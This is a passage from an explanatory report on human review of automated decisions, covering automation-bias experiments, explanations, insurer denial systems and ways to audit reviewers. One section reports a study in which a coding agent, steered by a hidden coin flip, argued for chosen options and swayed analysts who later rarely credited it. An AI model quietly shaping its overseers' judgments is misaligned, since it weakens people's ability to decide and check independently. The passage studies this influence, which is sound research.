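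Skitka's students had instruments they knew to be perfect, so following the aid against those instruments was a bias, unlike the deference of a doctor who rationally yields. Few reviewers in hospitals or courts have instruments that reliable, and it is often unclear whether a reviewer who deferred reasoned badly or made a sound decision that turned out wrong. Remedies aimed at the reviewer can help only if the reviewer has evidence that the machine lacks, or can get some by checking.

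### Judging first and forcing a pause

The most direct way to protect a reviewer's own judgment is to ask for it before showing the machine's. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other interface steps, making people wait for the advice and making them request it. According to Romeo and Conti's summary, people followed fewer wrong recommendations with these steps than when the advice came with a simple explanation or a statement of uncertainty, and they did about equally well when the recommendations were right. But they disliked the steps and found them more demanding, and the designs they preferred tended to produce worse decisions. An organisation that chooses software by asking staff what they like may therefore choose the less safe version.

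Agudo and colleagues also found, in 2024, that people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Judging first has therefore reduced this error in more than one laboratory, but its effect on overall accuracy is less clear. When Cabitza and colleagues compared the two orders in medical diagnosis, accuracy was higher when the advice came first, although wrong advice was also more influential. Some of those who judged first held too firmly to their initial answer, while others trusted the AI too much after it had agreed with them. This fits the worked example, in which a reviewer who is less accurate than the machine does harm by keeping to their own answer.

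Judging first also takes the most time, because the reviewer has to do all the work the software was meant to save. If an unaided judgment takes four minutes, a reviewer with sixty cases a day will spend four hours a day on judgments made before seeing the advice. Hurrying reduces the benefit. Cao and colleagues found that people with less time for the final decision moved further towards the AI's answer, while people with longer to study the case beforehand relied more on their own. A compulsory wait adds only the length of the wait, and a request button adds only a click, but even a short delay is unsuitable for emergencies such as sepsis.

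Reminding people to check a machine's advice seems to do nothing. In a second experiment, Skitka's team had 144 students fly the same simulator, some alone and some in pairs. For half of them, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive. Neither the prompt nor the second crew member reduced errors of either kind, and a related simulation with professional pilots also found the bias in two-person crews. These results raise doubts about the EU's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match, though the comparison is imperfect. Skitka's co-pilots shared a screen with the pilot and had multiplication problems to solve, whereas the EU rule requires two separate checks.

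### Showing how sure the machine is

A reviewer who can't tell which recommendations are doubtful has no good way to decide where to spend effort. Showing the system's confidence in each answer is meant to solve this, and it takes only a glance to read. *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 37.5 per cent of the AI's mistakes when they saw its estimated chance of being right, but only 16.2 per cent when they saw a fluent explanation. In August, however, the researchers posted a revision reporting that the differences between the study's four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The result is promising but needs replication. In Buçinca's experiment, a display of uncertainty did less than the forced steps to prevent people from deferring to wrong advice.

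A less precise risk score can be more useful. In a randomised experiment with loan specialists, Hoong replaced a continuous risk score with a coarser signal, split at a threshold derived from theory. The specialists made better decisions with the coarse signal than with the continuous score or no AI at all, possibly because people give small differences in a score too much weight. Neither format helps when the system reports high confidence in a wrong answer, because reviewers are then less likely to check it.

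### Training

Skitka's second experiment also tested training. One group of students heard that they could check the aid's directives, another heard that they must, and a third learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. The trained students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. Training cut errors of commission by about a third compared with telling students they could check, but telling them they must check made no reliable difference.

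An experiment that briefed students on automation bias provides some of the most direct evidence for the EU AI Act's duty to make overseers aware of it. The results are also rather discouraging, because the briefed students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives and missed as many unannounced events as the other participants. The briefing takes only minutes, but the students flew their trials straight afterwards, so the experiment could not show whether the effect lasts through a month of routine work.

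Other studies in Romeo and Conti's review had similar results. In an experiment on hiring, Kupfer and colleagues found that people checked more thoroughly after being told that the AI could make errors, and that more thorough checking was associated with better decisions. Stressing the reviewers' responsibility had no significant effect on how much they checked. Dikmen and Burns found that giving non-experts knowledge of the subject made them less likely to follow wrong predictions. Such knowledge lets reviewers compare the machine's answer with what they know, but it can take years to acquire, and Bainbridge's argument implies that keeping it requires regular practice without the machine. Aviation Today suggests that pilots who sometimes switch off the computer to practise are probably better at monitoring it the rest of the time, though it cites no trial.

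### Explanations

The evidence that explanations help is mostly disappointing, although many people expect them to help most and American device law relies on them when it exempts software whose basis a doctor can independently review. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment, led from Harvard Business School, in which 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 real entries to a competition for ideas in global health. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

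Evaluators with either form of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those working alone. On subjective criteria, the rationale made them 12 points more likely to follow the recommendation. On objective criteria it made no significant difference, perhaps because they could check a factual claim against the entry. Experts were as susceptible as everyone else. Lane and colleagues stress that a language model's rationale is a plausible story produced in the same way as the recommendation, and does not show how the model reached its answer.

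A newer version of the paper, *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), compares the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. It reports that recommendations alone improved the quality of decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not, even though people followed them more. Evaluators who read rationales were especially likely to follow incorrect recommendations to reject. The researchers concluded that evaluators had relied on the rationales instead of checking the recommendations.

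*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), an experiment published in *Decision Support Systems*, looked for the psychological cause of people following an AI's wrong advice. The researchers asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. Everyone received advice from an AI that the researchers had altered to be right only half the time, and about half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced its answer. The researchers counted how often participants abandoned a correct judgment for a wrong recommendation, then estimated how this related to how transparent participants found the AI.

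Perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer wrong switches (a standardised coefficient of −0.255). But people who found the AI transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more wrong switches (0.211 and 0.217). The three coefficients sum to 0.173, a small net increase in wrong switches. This evidence against explanations is weaker than it appears because the researchers randomised the explanations but measured the beliefs in a survey after the task. The simple correlation between receiving explanations and making wrong switches was only 0.105, too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people.

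Studies have repeatedly found that explanations increase trust or reliance without reliably improving accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment in which written explanations raised reliance somewhat but left accuracy about the same, however persuasive they were. Several studies in Romeo and Conti's review report similar results. Evidence that explanations make decisions worse is less consistent. Explanations may help readers who know enough to test them. DHInsights describes a study in which explanations did not make physicians significantly more accurate but did bring their confidence closer to their actual accuracy. Explanations also take time to read, and they offer little protection if people read them instead of checking the case.

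An AI that can argue its side in conversation may be more persuasive than a paragraph on a screen. In *Who's Aligned to Whom* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a realistic statistical task that ended in a policy recommendation. The analysts worked with Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. Anthropic also ran the trial and summarised it in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). At four points in the analysis and again at the final recommendation, a coin flip that the analysts did not know about determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option.

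In the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Even analysts who already had a view were swayed, and the agent's preference raised the rate at which they switched sides by 53 percentage points. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error, and an error-catch rate could not measure its influence. The analysts' own accounts would not have revealed it either. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and when Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

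## How working conditions turn review into a formality

Many reviewers lack the time to weigh an AI's output that an analyst has before adopting an AI agent's argument. Even someone who distrusts the software and wants to check every output will approve cases unread if too many arrive, and will have little to check if the screen omits the facts that matter. Training can't help that person, because the problem is how managers set staffing, targets and access to information.

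### Seconds per case

Three numbers determine how long a team can spend on each case:

seconds per case = reviewers × working seconds per reviewer ÷ cases

If 5,400 cases arrive in a day, five reviewers working six hours each can give each case 20 seconds, about as long as Israeli officers reportedly took to approve some targets in Gaza. Giving every case five minutes would require 75 reviewers.

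Twenty seconds per case is an average, and a sensible team would spend more time on the harder cases. If the reviewers spent five seconds on each of the 4,860 easiest cases, they would have 155 seconds for each of the other 540. But they would need to know which cases were easy. If they rely on the software to sort them, they will spend only five seconds on the cases it gets wrong with high confidence.

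Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, argues that pressure on reviewers will grow because AI output keeps getting cheaper and faster, while a person can check only so much in a day and the law still holds people liable for the result. Naito concludes that as AI becomes more capable, organisations will have to use it less in work where errors can cause large losses. The argument is theoretical, and the conclusion follows only if a person must check every output. An organisation could instead let tested software handle some cases alone, which would at least make the delegation open.

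### Cigna's PxDx

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the American health insurer Cigna denied claims for certain tests and procedures. Its system, PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), is closer to a lookup table than to modern AI. Cigna listed the illnesses that justified each test or procedure. If the diagnosis on a claim was not on the list, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a doctor employed by Cigna to sign. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said submitting fifty denials took ten seconds.

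At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about two months for 100 doctors working six hours a day. Proper review would also have removed much of the financial reason for denying the claims. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had paid many cheap claims. Before adding a nerve test to the list, Cigna estimated in 2014 that this would block 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. Those denials were worthwhile only if reviewing them cost very little. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

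More time might not have helped much, because the doctors also lacked information. Cigna's lawyers say in a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. The software had already compared the procedure with the diagnosis, so an unhurried doctor looking at the same codes would rarely have found grounds to disagree. Any reason for an exception was more likely in the patient's file. Cigna denied a claim from Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer who read his medical record overturned it, seven months after the test.

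Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It says the system speeds up payment for correctly coded claims and withholds only payment, not care, because the review comes after treatment. In court it disputes the 1.2-second figure, and Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, alleging "superficial rubber-stamping". In March 2025 the judge dismissed their main claim, which sought the benefits themselves, because they could not point to a plan term that required coverage or prohibited a system like PxDx. He let some of them pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, given that Cigna itself required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health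 claims* (2025). The unfair-competition claim also relies on a California rule, older than SB 1120, that allows only licensed professionals to decide whether care is needed. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed that the two remaining named plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent a wider class. Trial is set for 30 November 2027.

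### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The dispute over UnitedHealth, another American insurer, concerns a prediction rather than a lookup table. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with about six million others to estimate how many days of rehabilitation the patient will need. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, also describes internal documents under which staff had a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length and risked discipline if they missed it.

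For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff could not grant one extra day without missing it. If it applied on average, staff could give one patient an extra day only by shortening another's stay.

Such a target discourages staff from using what they know. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe an algorithm that approves sending home a patient who cannot walk on level ground. The algorithm lacks the information that the patient lives up several flights of stairs, which a care coordinator would know from speaking to the family. This kind of evidence can make a human check worthwhile, but acting on it would count against the coordinator. Janhonen and colleagues call the result "decision substitution" and blame both productivity pressure and outputs too complex to assess in the time available.

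UnitedHealth says the claim that nH Predict makes coverage decisions is a "faulty premise", and the court has not yet ruled on that question. The contract claims survived because the company's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed the program to replace physicians' decisions, and records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the program's source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase alone does not show that doctors stopped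 deciding, since the company may have tightened its policies at the same time. Records from before and after the change could help separate the two explanations.

The often-repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90 per cent error rate" is weaker evidence. The figure comes from the complaint and is the share of appealed denials that patients won. The complaint also says that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. The 0.2 per cent is doubtful for these patients, who were in private Medicare Advantage plans. PBS News Hour gave the same figure for insurance denials in general in 2021, whereas Potter says that about 12 per cent of the requests Medicare Advantage plans denied in 2023 were appealed. More than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded, so patients overturned roughly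 one denial in ten. Some probably won by sending in better paperwork, and nobody re-examined most of the denials that stood. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PxDx denial. When so few people appeal, an insurer learns little about its reviewers' mistakes.

The plaintiffs must apply to represent a class by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, under the same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they were paying for human review. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar claims over prices filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) argues that the request came too late.

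### The price of disagreeing

Reviewers can have good reasons to agree even without a target. In many systems, agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a written explanation. If the explanation takes two minutes and the average case gets 20 seconds, each override uses up the time for six other cases.

Reviewers also risk more blame for wrongly overriding a system than for wrongly agreeing with it. A reviewer who approves a wrong recommendation can point to the system, but one who rejects a correct recommendation has left a signed record of going against it. Suppose the first mistake brings 2 units of blame and the second brings 10. A reviewer who thinks the system is 60 per cent likely to be wrong expects 1.2 units from agreeing (0.6 × 2) and 4 from overriding (0.4 × 10). A reviewer trying to minimise blame would therefore agree unless they thought the system was more than 83 per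 cent likely to be wrong.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders judge reviewers this way. In 2021 Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked about 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose patients had come to harm. When an AI had recommended standard care, doctors seemed less liable if they had accepted the advice than if they had rejected it. Rejecting a recommendation of unusual care gave doctors no similar protection. These cases were hypothetical, and real pressures can also lead reviewers to reject a machine's advice. A parole board that expects blame for every crime by a released prisoner may reject low risk scores too readily.

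### The moral crumple zone

The person who approved a decision may take the blame even if they had little power to change it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish argued, for example, that public accounts of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 blamed the operators more than their limited control justified.

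Operators may not feel that they decided anything. Faas, Uth and colleagues (*Don't blame me*, 2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen listed six possible actions, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them selectable. Participants could also reject them all. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their own responsibility.

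People with only one selectable action felt less responsible than everyone else and reported a weaker causal link to the drone's crash. They did not assign the developer more responsibility to make up the difference. They rejected their only option in 22 of about 700 decisions. But in the first nine emergencies, they chose better than the other groups because the AI's remaining option was always right.

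Faas and colleagues found that two options were enough to restore the feeling of responsibility, with no significant difference between two, four and six. This is encouraging for designers who want to remove dangerous choices, but a company could also add a useless second option so that staff feel responsible for an outcome they can't improve. The researchers warn against such "pseudo-choices". The participants were novices with nothing real at stake, and the experiment measured how responsible they felt, not whom others would blame.

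### Do oversight rules protect bad tools?

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that such policies can make matters worse. He argued that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, but that having a person involved reassures the public. An agency can therefore adopt a tool too flawed to run alone, and the agency and the vendor can avoid accountability when it causes harm. Green would require the agency to prove beforehand that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and then to seek democratic approval.

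Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The rule was meant to prevent unfair denials, but under PxDx, doctors signed off in about a second, which made bulk denials look like medical judgments.

The lawsuits also provide a reply to Green, since the plaintiffs suing Cigna and UnitedHealth would have had less to sue over without a duty or promise of human review. The Cigna plaintiffs lost their claim to the benefits themselves, and what remains of their case depends largely on who should have reviewed their insurance claims. UnitedHealth's patients have a contract case because the company promised that people would decide. Still, three years after the patients sued, neither court has decided whether the reviews were real, so this protection is slow.

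Another reply is that overloaded workplaces and short experiments show only that bad oversight fails, and that reviewers with enough time, information and authority could do better. This may be true, but anyone relying on a reviewer would first have to show that those conditions existed, which is much of Green's point.

### Changing the conditions

A caseload cap is the most direct remedy. With a minimum of three minutes per case, the five reviewers could review 600 a day instead of 5,400. How the other 4,800 are handled then matters more than the cap. An insurer can pay them unreviewed, as Cigna once did with the nerve test, and lose some money, but a hospital can't leave 4,800 possible sepsis cases in a queue. Naito also proposes banning batch approval, which would stop reviewers from denying fifty claims with one click but wouldn't make them open each file.

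Naito also proposes a ceiling on adoption rates. If that means limiting the share of outputs a reviewer may accept, it could backfire. If the software is right 98 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 95 per cent, even a perfect reviewer would have to reject three correct recommendations in every hundred.

If reviewers must give written reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, overriding the software no longer takes more work than agreeing with it. But one minute of writing for each of 5,400 cases takes 90 hours, and the five reviewers have 30 between them, so the rule also needs a cap on the number of cases. Reviewers under pressure will also paste in stock phrases. Asking them for a relevant fact from the file that the software did not use would make pasting harder, and an auditor could check the answer.

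Audits should include approvals, because an organisation that examines only overrides will miss every error the reviewer and machine agreed on. Another doctor could judge a random sample of approved cases from the full files without seeing the earlier results. At five minutes each, 200 cases take about 17 hours, and if 5 per cent of approvals are wrong, the sample should contain about ten errors. Unlike appeals, a random sample does not depend on which patients have the energy to complain. Auditors could also plant known errors among the cases as a further test.

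Reviewing every case twice with the same staff would cut the time for each review from 20 seconds to 10, so it makes sense to reserve second reviews for the most serious decisions. The second reviewer also needs to be independent. In Skitka's simulator, adding a crew member who shared the pilot's screen did not reduce errors. In van Terheyden's case, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outsider reversed it. This is only one case, but an insurer's employee has less reason than an outsider to overturn a colleague's decision.

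None of this will help much if employers penalize staff for disagreeing with the machine. Employers can drop speed scorecards and targets tied to its predictions, and judge an override by what the reviewer knew at the time, not by how the case turned out. The same auditors need to examine overrides too, because careless ones shouldn't be protected. These changes cost less than hiring 70 more reviewers, but a company that bought the software to save money may resist them more.

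## Measuring whether the human reviewer changes the outcome

An audit of approvals and overrides supplies the numbers needed to work out whether a reviewer does any good. Let *e* be the share of the software's recommendations that are wrong, *c* the reviewer's error-catch rate and *f* their false-override rate. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer, and rejecting a right one gives a wrong answer. The reviewer therefore corrects *e* × *c* of all cases and spoils (1 − *e*) × *f* of them:

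change in accuracy = *e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f*

The override rate adds the same two terms together, so it does not distinguish a correction from a new mistake.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations and 5 per cent of them are wrong. Reviewer A catches 20 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects 3 per cent of the right ones. Reviewer B catches 67.5 per cent and rejects 0.5 per cent. On average, the results are:

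| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 50) | 10 | 33.75 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 950) | 28.5 | 4.75 |
| Total overrides | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| Errors after review | 68.5 | 21 |

Without a reviewer, there would be 50 errors. Reviewer A raises the number to 68.5 and reviewer B cuts it to 21, but an inspector who saw only their override rates could not tell them apart.

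A low override rate does not prove delegation because, as Baum and Laux point out, a supervisor who never steps in might still have stopped a defective output if one had appeared. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring delegation from the low override rates reported for risk scores in Catalonia and Spain. The error-catch rate measures whether supervisors would stop defective outputs.

A reviewer improves accuracy only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. Rearranged, the break-even condition is:

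*c* / *f* = (1 − *e*) / *e*

If the software is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a reviewer does more good than harm only if they are more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. This ratio is about 7 for A and 135 for B. At an error rate of 1 per cent, it must exceed 99. A would be useful if the software were wrong more than 13 per cent of the time, and even B would do net harm if the software were wrong less than about 0.7 per cent of the time. The doctor in the earlier example who always insisted on their own answer caught 90 per cent of errors, but their ratio was only 9, well below the 49 required for software with a 2 per cent error rate.

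Real catch rates can be well below B's. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode 40.0 per cent of wrong AI advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. If the software were wrong 5 per cent of the time, reviewers who caught 40 per cent of its errors would do more harm than good once they rejected more than about 2 per cent of its right answers.

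The formula weights all errors equally. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than 2.85 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, even reviewer A is worth having. When there are more than two options, as with drug doses, *c* should count only rejections that led to a right answer.

The result also depends on which outputs an auditor counts. Suppose that 10 of the 12 patients flagged overnight on the sepsis ward have sepsis, and so do 10 of the 288 whom the software did not flag. A doctor who rejects both false alarms has caught every wrong alert, but only 2 of the software's 12 errors across all 300 patients, or 17 per cent. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found similar unevenness in automated hiring, where a manager may weigh up the successful candidates properly but reject others in the same recruitment process with a click because of a low score. An average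 over all the applicants would hide this difference, so auditors should calculate these rates separately for each kind of recommendation.

### Time stamps and changed minds

Of the measures that don't require knowing the right answer, decision time is the easiest to collect. A very short time can expose a sham review, but a longer one is little proof that the review was effective. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Their time stamps would have shown steady work, but not whether they had found the mistakes.

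Researchers also measure how often people agree with a system. However, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that people may have reached the same answer by themselves. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people for their own answer first. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the "switch fraction" as the number of decisions in which people switched to the system's answer, divided by the number in which they first disagreed with it. When the answer is a quantity, researchers use the "weight of advice", which measures how far people move from their first answer towards the system's. If a judge would have imposed a sentence of 10 months, but imposes 16 after seeing a recommendation of 20, the judge has moved 60 per cent of the way.

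*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that reliance can't be measured in cases where the person's first answer matches the system's. Leaving out those cases would exclude 884 of the 1,000 patients in the earlier example of the doctor and the program. Switching to the system's answer is also neither good nor bad in itself, since the advice may be right or wrong.

Asking reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation can change the behaviour under study, because judging first makes people less likely to follow wrong advice. A study that does this may therefore underestimate how often people defer to the AI in a workplace where the recommendation is on the screen from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, of which 20 asked for a first answer, 20 used novices and seven used a simulated AI. Many also used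 questionnaires about trust or confidence, which do not show whether people relied on the AI when they should have.

### Telling good advice from bad

Researchers who know the right answers can separate useful switches from harmful ones. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often people kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

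Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI were both wrong. If a doctor and a program make mistakes about the same patients, the doctor catches almost none of the program's errors, yet there may be no cases for measuring self-reliance. An auditor checking whether patients are safe also needs the error-catch rate.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of loss in decisions people make with AI advice. Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too rarely when the person and the AI disagree, and discrimination loss comes from siding with it in the wrong cases. This distinction resolves a contradiction in earlier experiments. Human-AI teams often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow it too little, but in several of these experiments most of the lost accuracy came from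 accepting wrong advice, which looks like following it too much.

The earlier example of the doctor who should overrule the program only on clear-cut patients shows the difference. Under that policy, the doctor sided with the program in about 87 per cent of disagreements, and 15 errors per 1,000 remained. A second doctor who sided with the program equally often, but chose the cases at random, would make about 30 errors per 1,000, compared with 20 for the program alone. The second doctor's level of reliance is exactly right, so the entire loss is discrimination loss. Training such doctors to trust the program more or less would not address the problem, because they need help recognising which cases they are good at.

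### Planting known errors

Good software makes few mistakes, so an organisation may wait a long time to observe enough of them to test whether reviewers catch them. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, it would need about 50,000 cases to see 50 natural errors. Planting errors is quicker, and the auditor knows the right answer because they chose it.

Airports have long tested screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) compared about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, with covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the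 projected threats were also more likely to pass the covert tests. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79 per cent) than of the projected ones, some of which look artificial, so the scores are better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real threats they would miss.

Scoring one reviewer fairly takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 tests per airport screener were enough for 70 per cent of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 80 per cent if a score has consequences for someone's job, which took 214 tests on average. The airport planted threats in 2.9 per cent of bags, so 100 tests meant roughly 3,450 bags. At that rate, a doctor who reviewed 12 sepsis alerts a night would need about 287 nights to complete 100 tests. A hospital could plant errors more often, or measure the team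 as a whole instead of each doctor. About 100 planted errors spread across a team would estimate its catch rate to within roughly 10 percentage points.

The airport data contained no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids. This gap is serious because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. An auditor should therefore include recommendations known to be right and measure how often reviewers reject them. The auditor should also make sure planted errors cause no harm. When an airport screener reports a projected threat, the system immediately identifies it as fake, and the screener then examines the real bag. A hospital would have to withdraw each false recommendation before anyone acted on it, including those the doctor approved.

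The X-ray machines did not recommend an answer, so these tests measured how well people searched, not whether they could resist advice. The ICO's *Human review* lists "mystery shopping exercises", which come closer to testing the latter by giving reviewers deliberately misleading information to see if they disagree with the AI. The ICO also expects organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. The tests may make reviewers more careful, since people tend to overlook things they rarely see, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the tests continue.

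### Human alone, machine alone and both together

None of these tests shows whether the organisation would do better without the software or without the reviewer. To find out, researchers compare the human alone, the machine alone and the two together on similar cases. They need to know the right answers, or at least have an agreed way to score performance. They can test the machine alone without putting anyone at risk by scoring its recommendations on past cases.

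*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, which expresses them as multiples of the typical spread in the data. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). This loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as text, there was a gain of 0.19, but it was not distinguishable from zero.

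Relative skill mattered more. When the human was better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI was better, adding the human made the results worse (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, in which the AI was 73 per cent accurate at two different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was 4 percentage points worse than the AI alone. People classifying birds were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was 17 points better than the AI alone. They must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 cases, or 63 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

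Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's October 2026 update, covers only generative AI and includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents compiled it with little human involvement. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, since few experiments tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, similarly found that clinicians working with AI did not always outperform AI alone, and called the evidence preliminary.

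These averages describe the experiments that researchers chose to run, and results varied widely. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical participant had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 papers included such feedback. When people saw AI explanations without feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). When people had both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (0.30) but uncertain. No experiment had varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. If feedback does help, a doctor who learns the next day whether a patient had sepsis has a better chance of becoming a useful reviewer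 than a judge who rarely hears what happened to a defendant.

### When the right answer is hidden or does not exist

A judge's decision can hide the evidence needed to assess it. If the judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have reoffended if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, get round part of it by randomising whether the judge sees the recommendation. Suppose a court does this for two groups of 1,000 defendants:

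| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, reoffended | 140 | 125 |
| Released, did not reoffend | 560 | 555 |
| Detained | 300 | 320 |

Let *N* be the number in each group who would not reoffend if released. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judge wrongly detained *N* − 560 people without the score and *N* − 555 with it, an increase of 5. Wrongful releases fell by 15. If the two kinds of error count equally, seeing the score prevented 10 errors overall, whatever the value of *N*.

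The method requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision. It can set upper and lower limits on the accuracy of the software alone but can't measure it exactly, because the software would have released some people whom the judge detained. Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where showing judges the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions.

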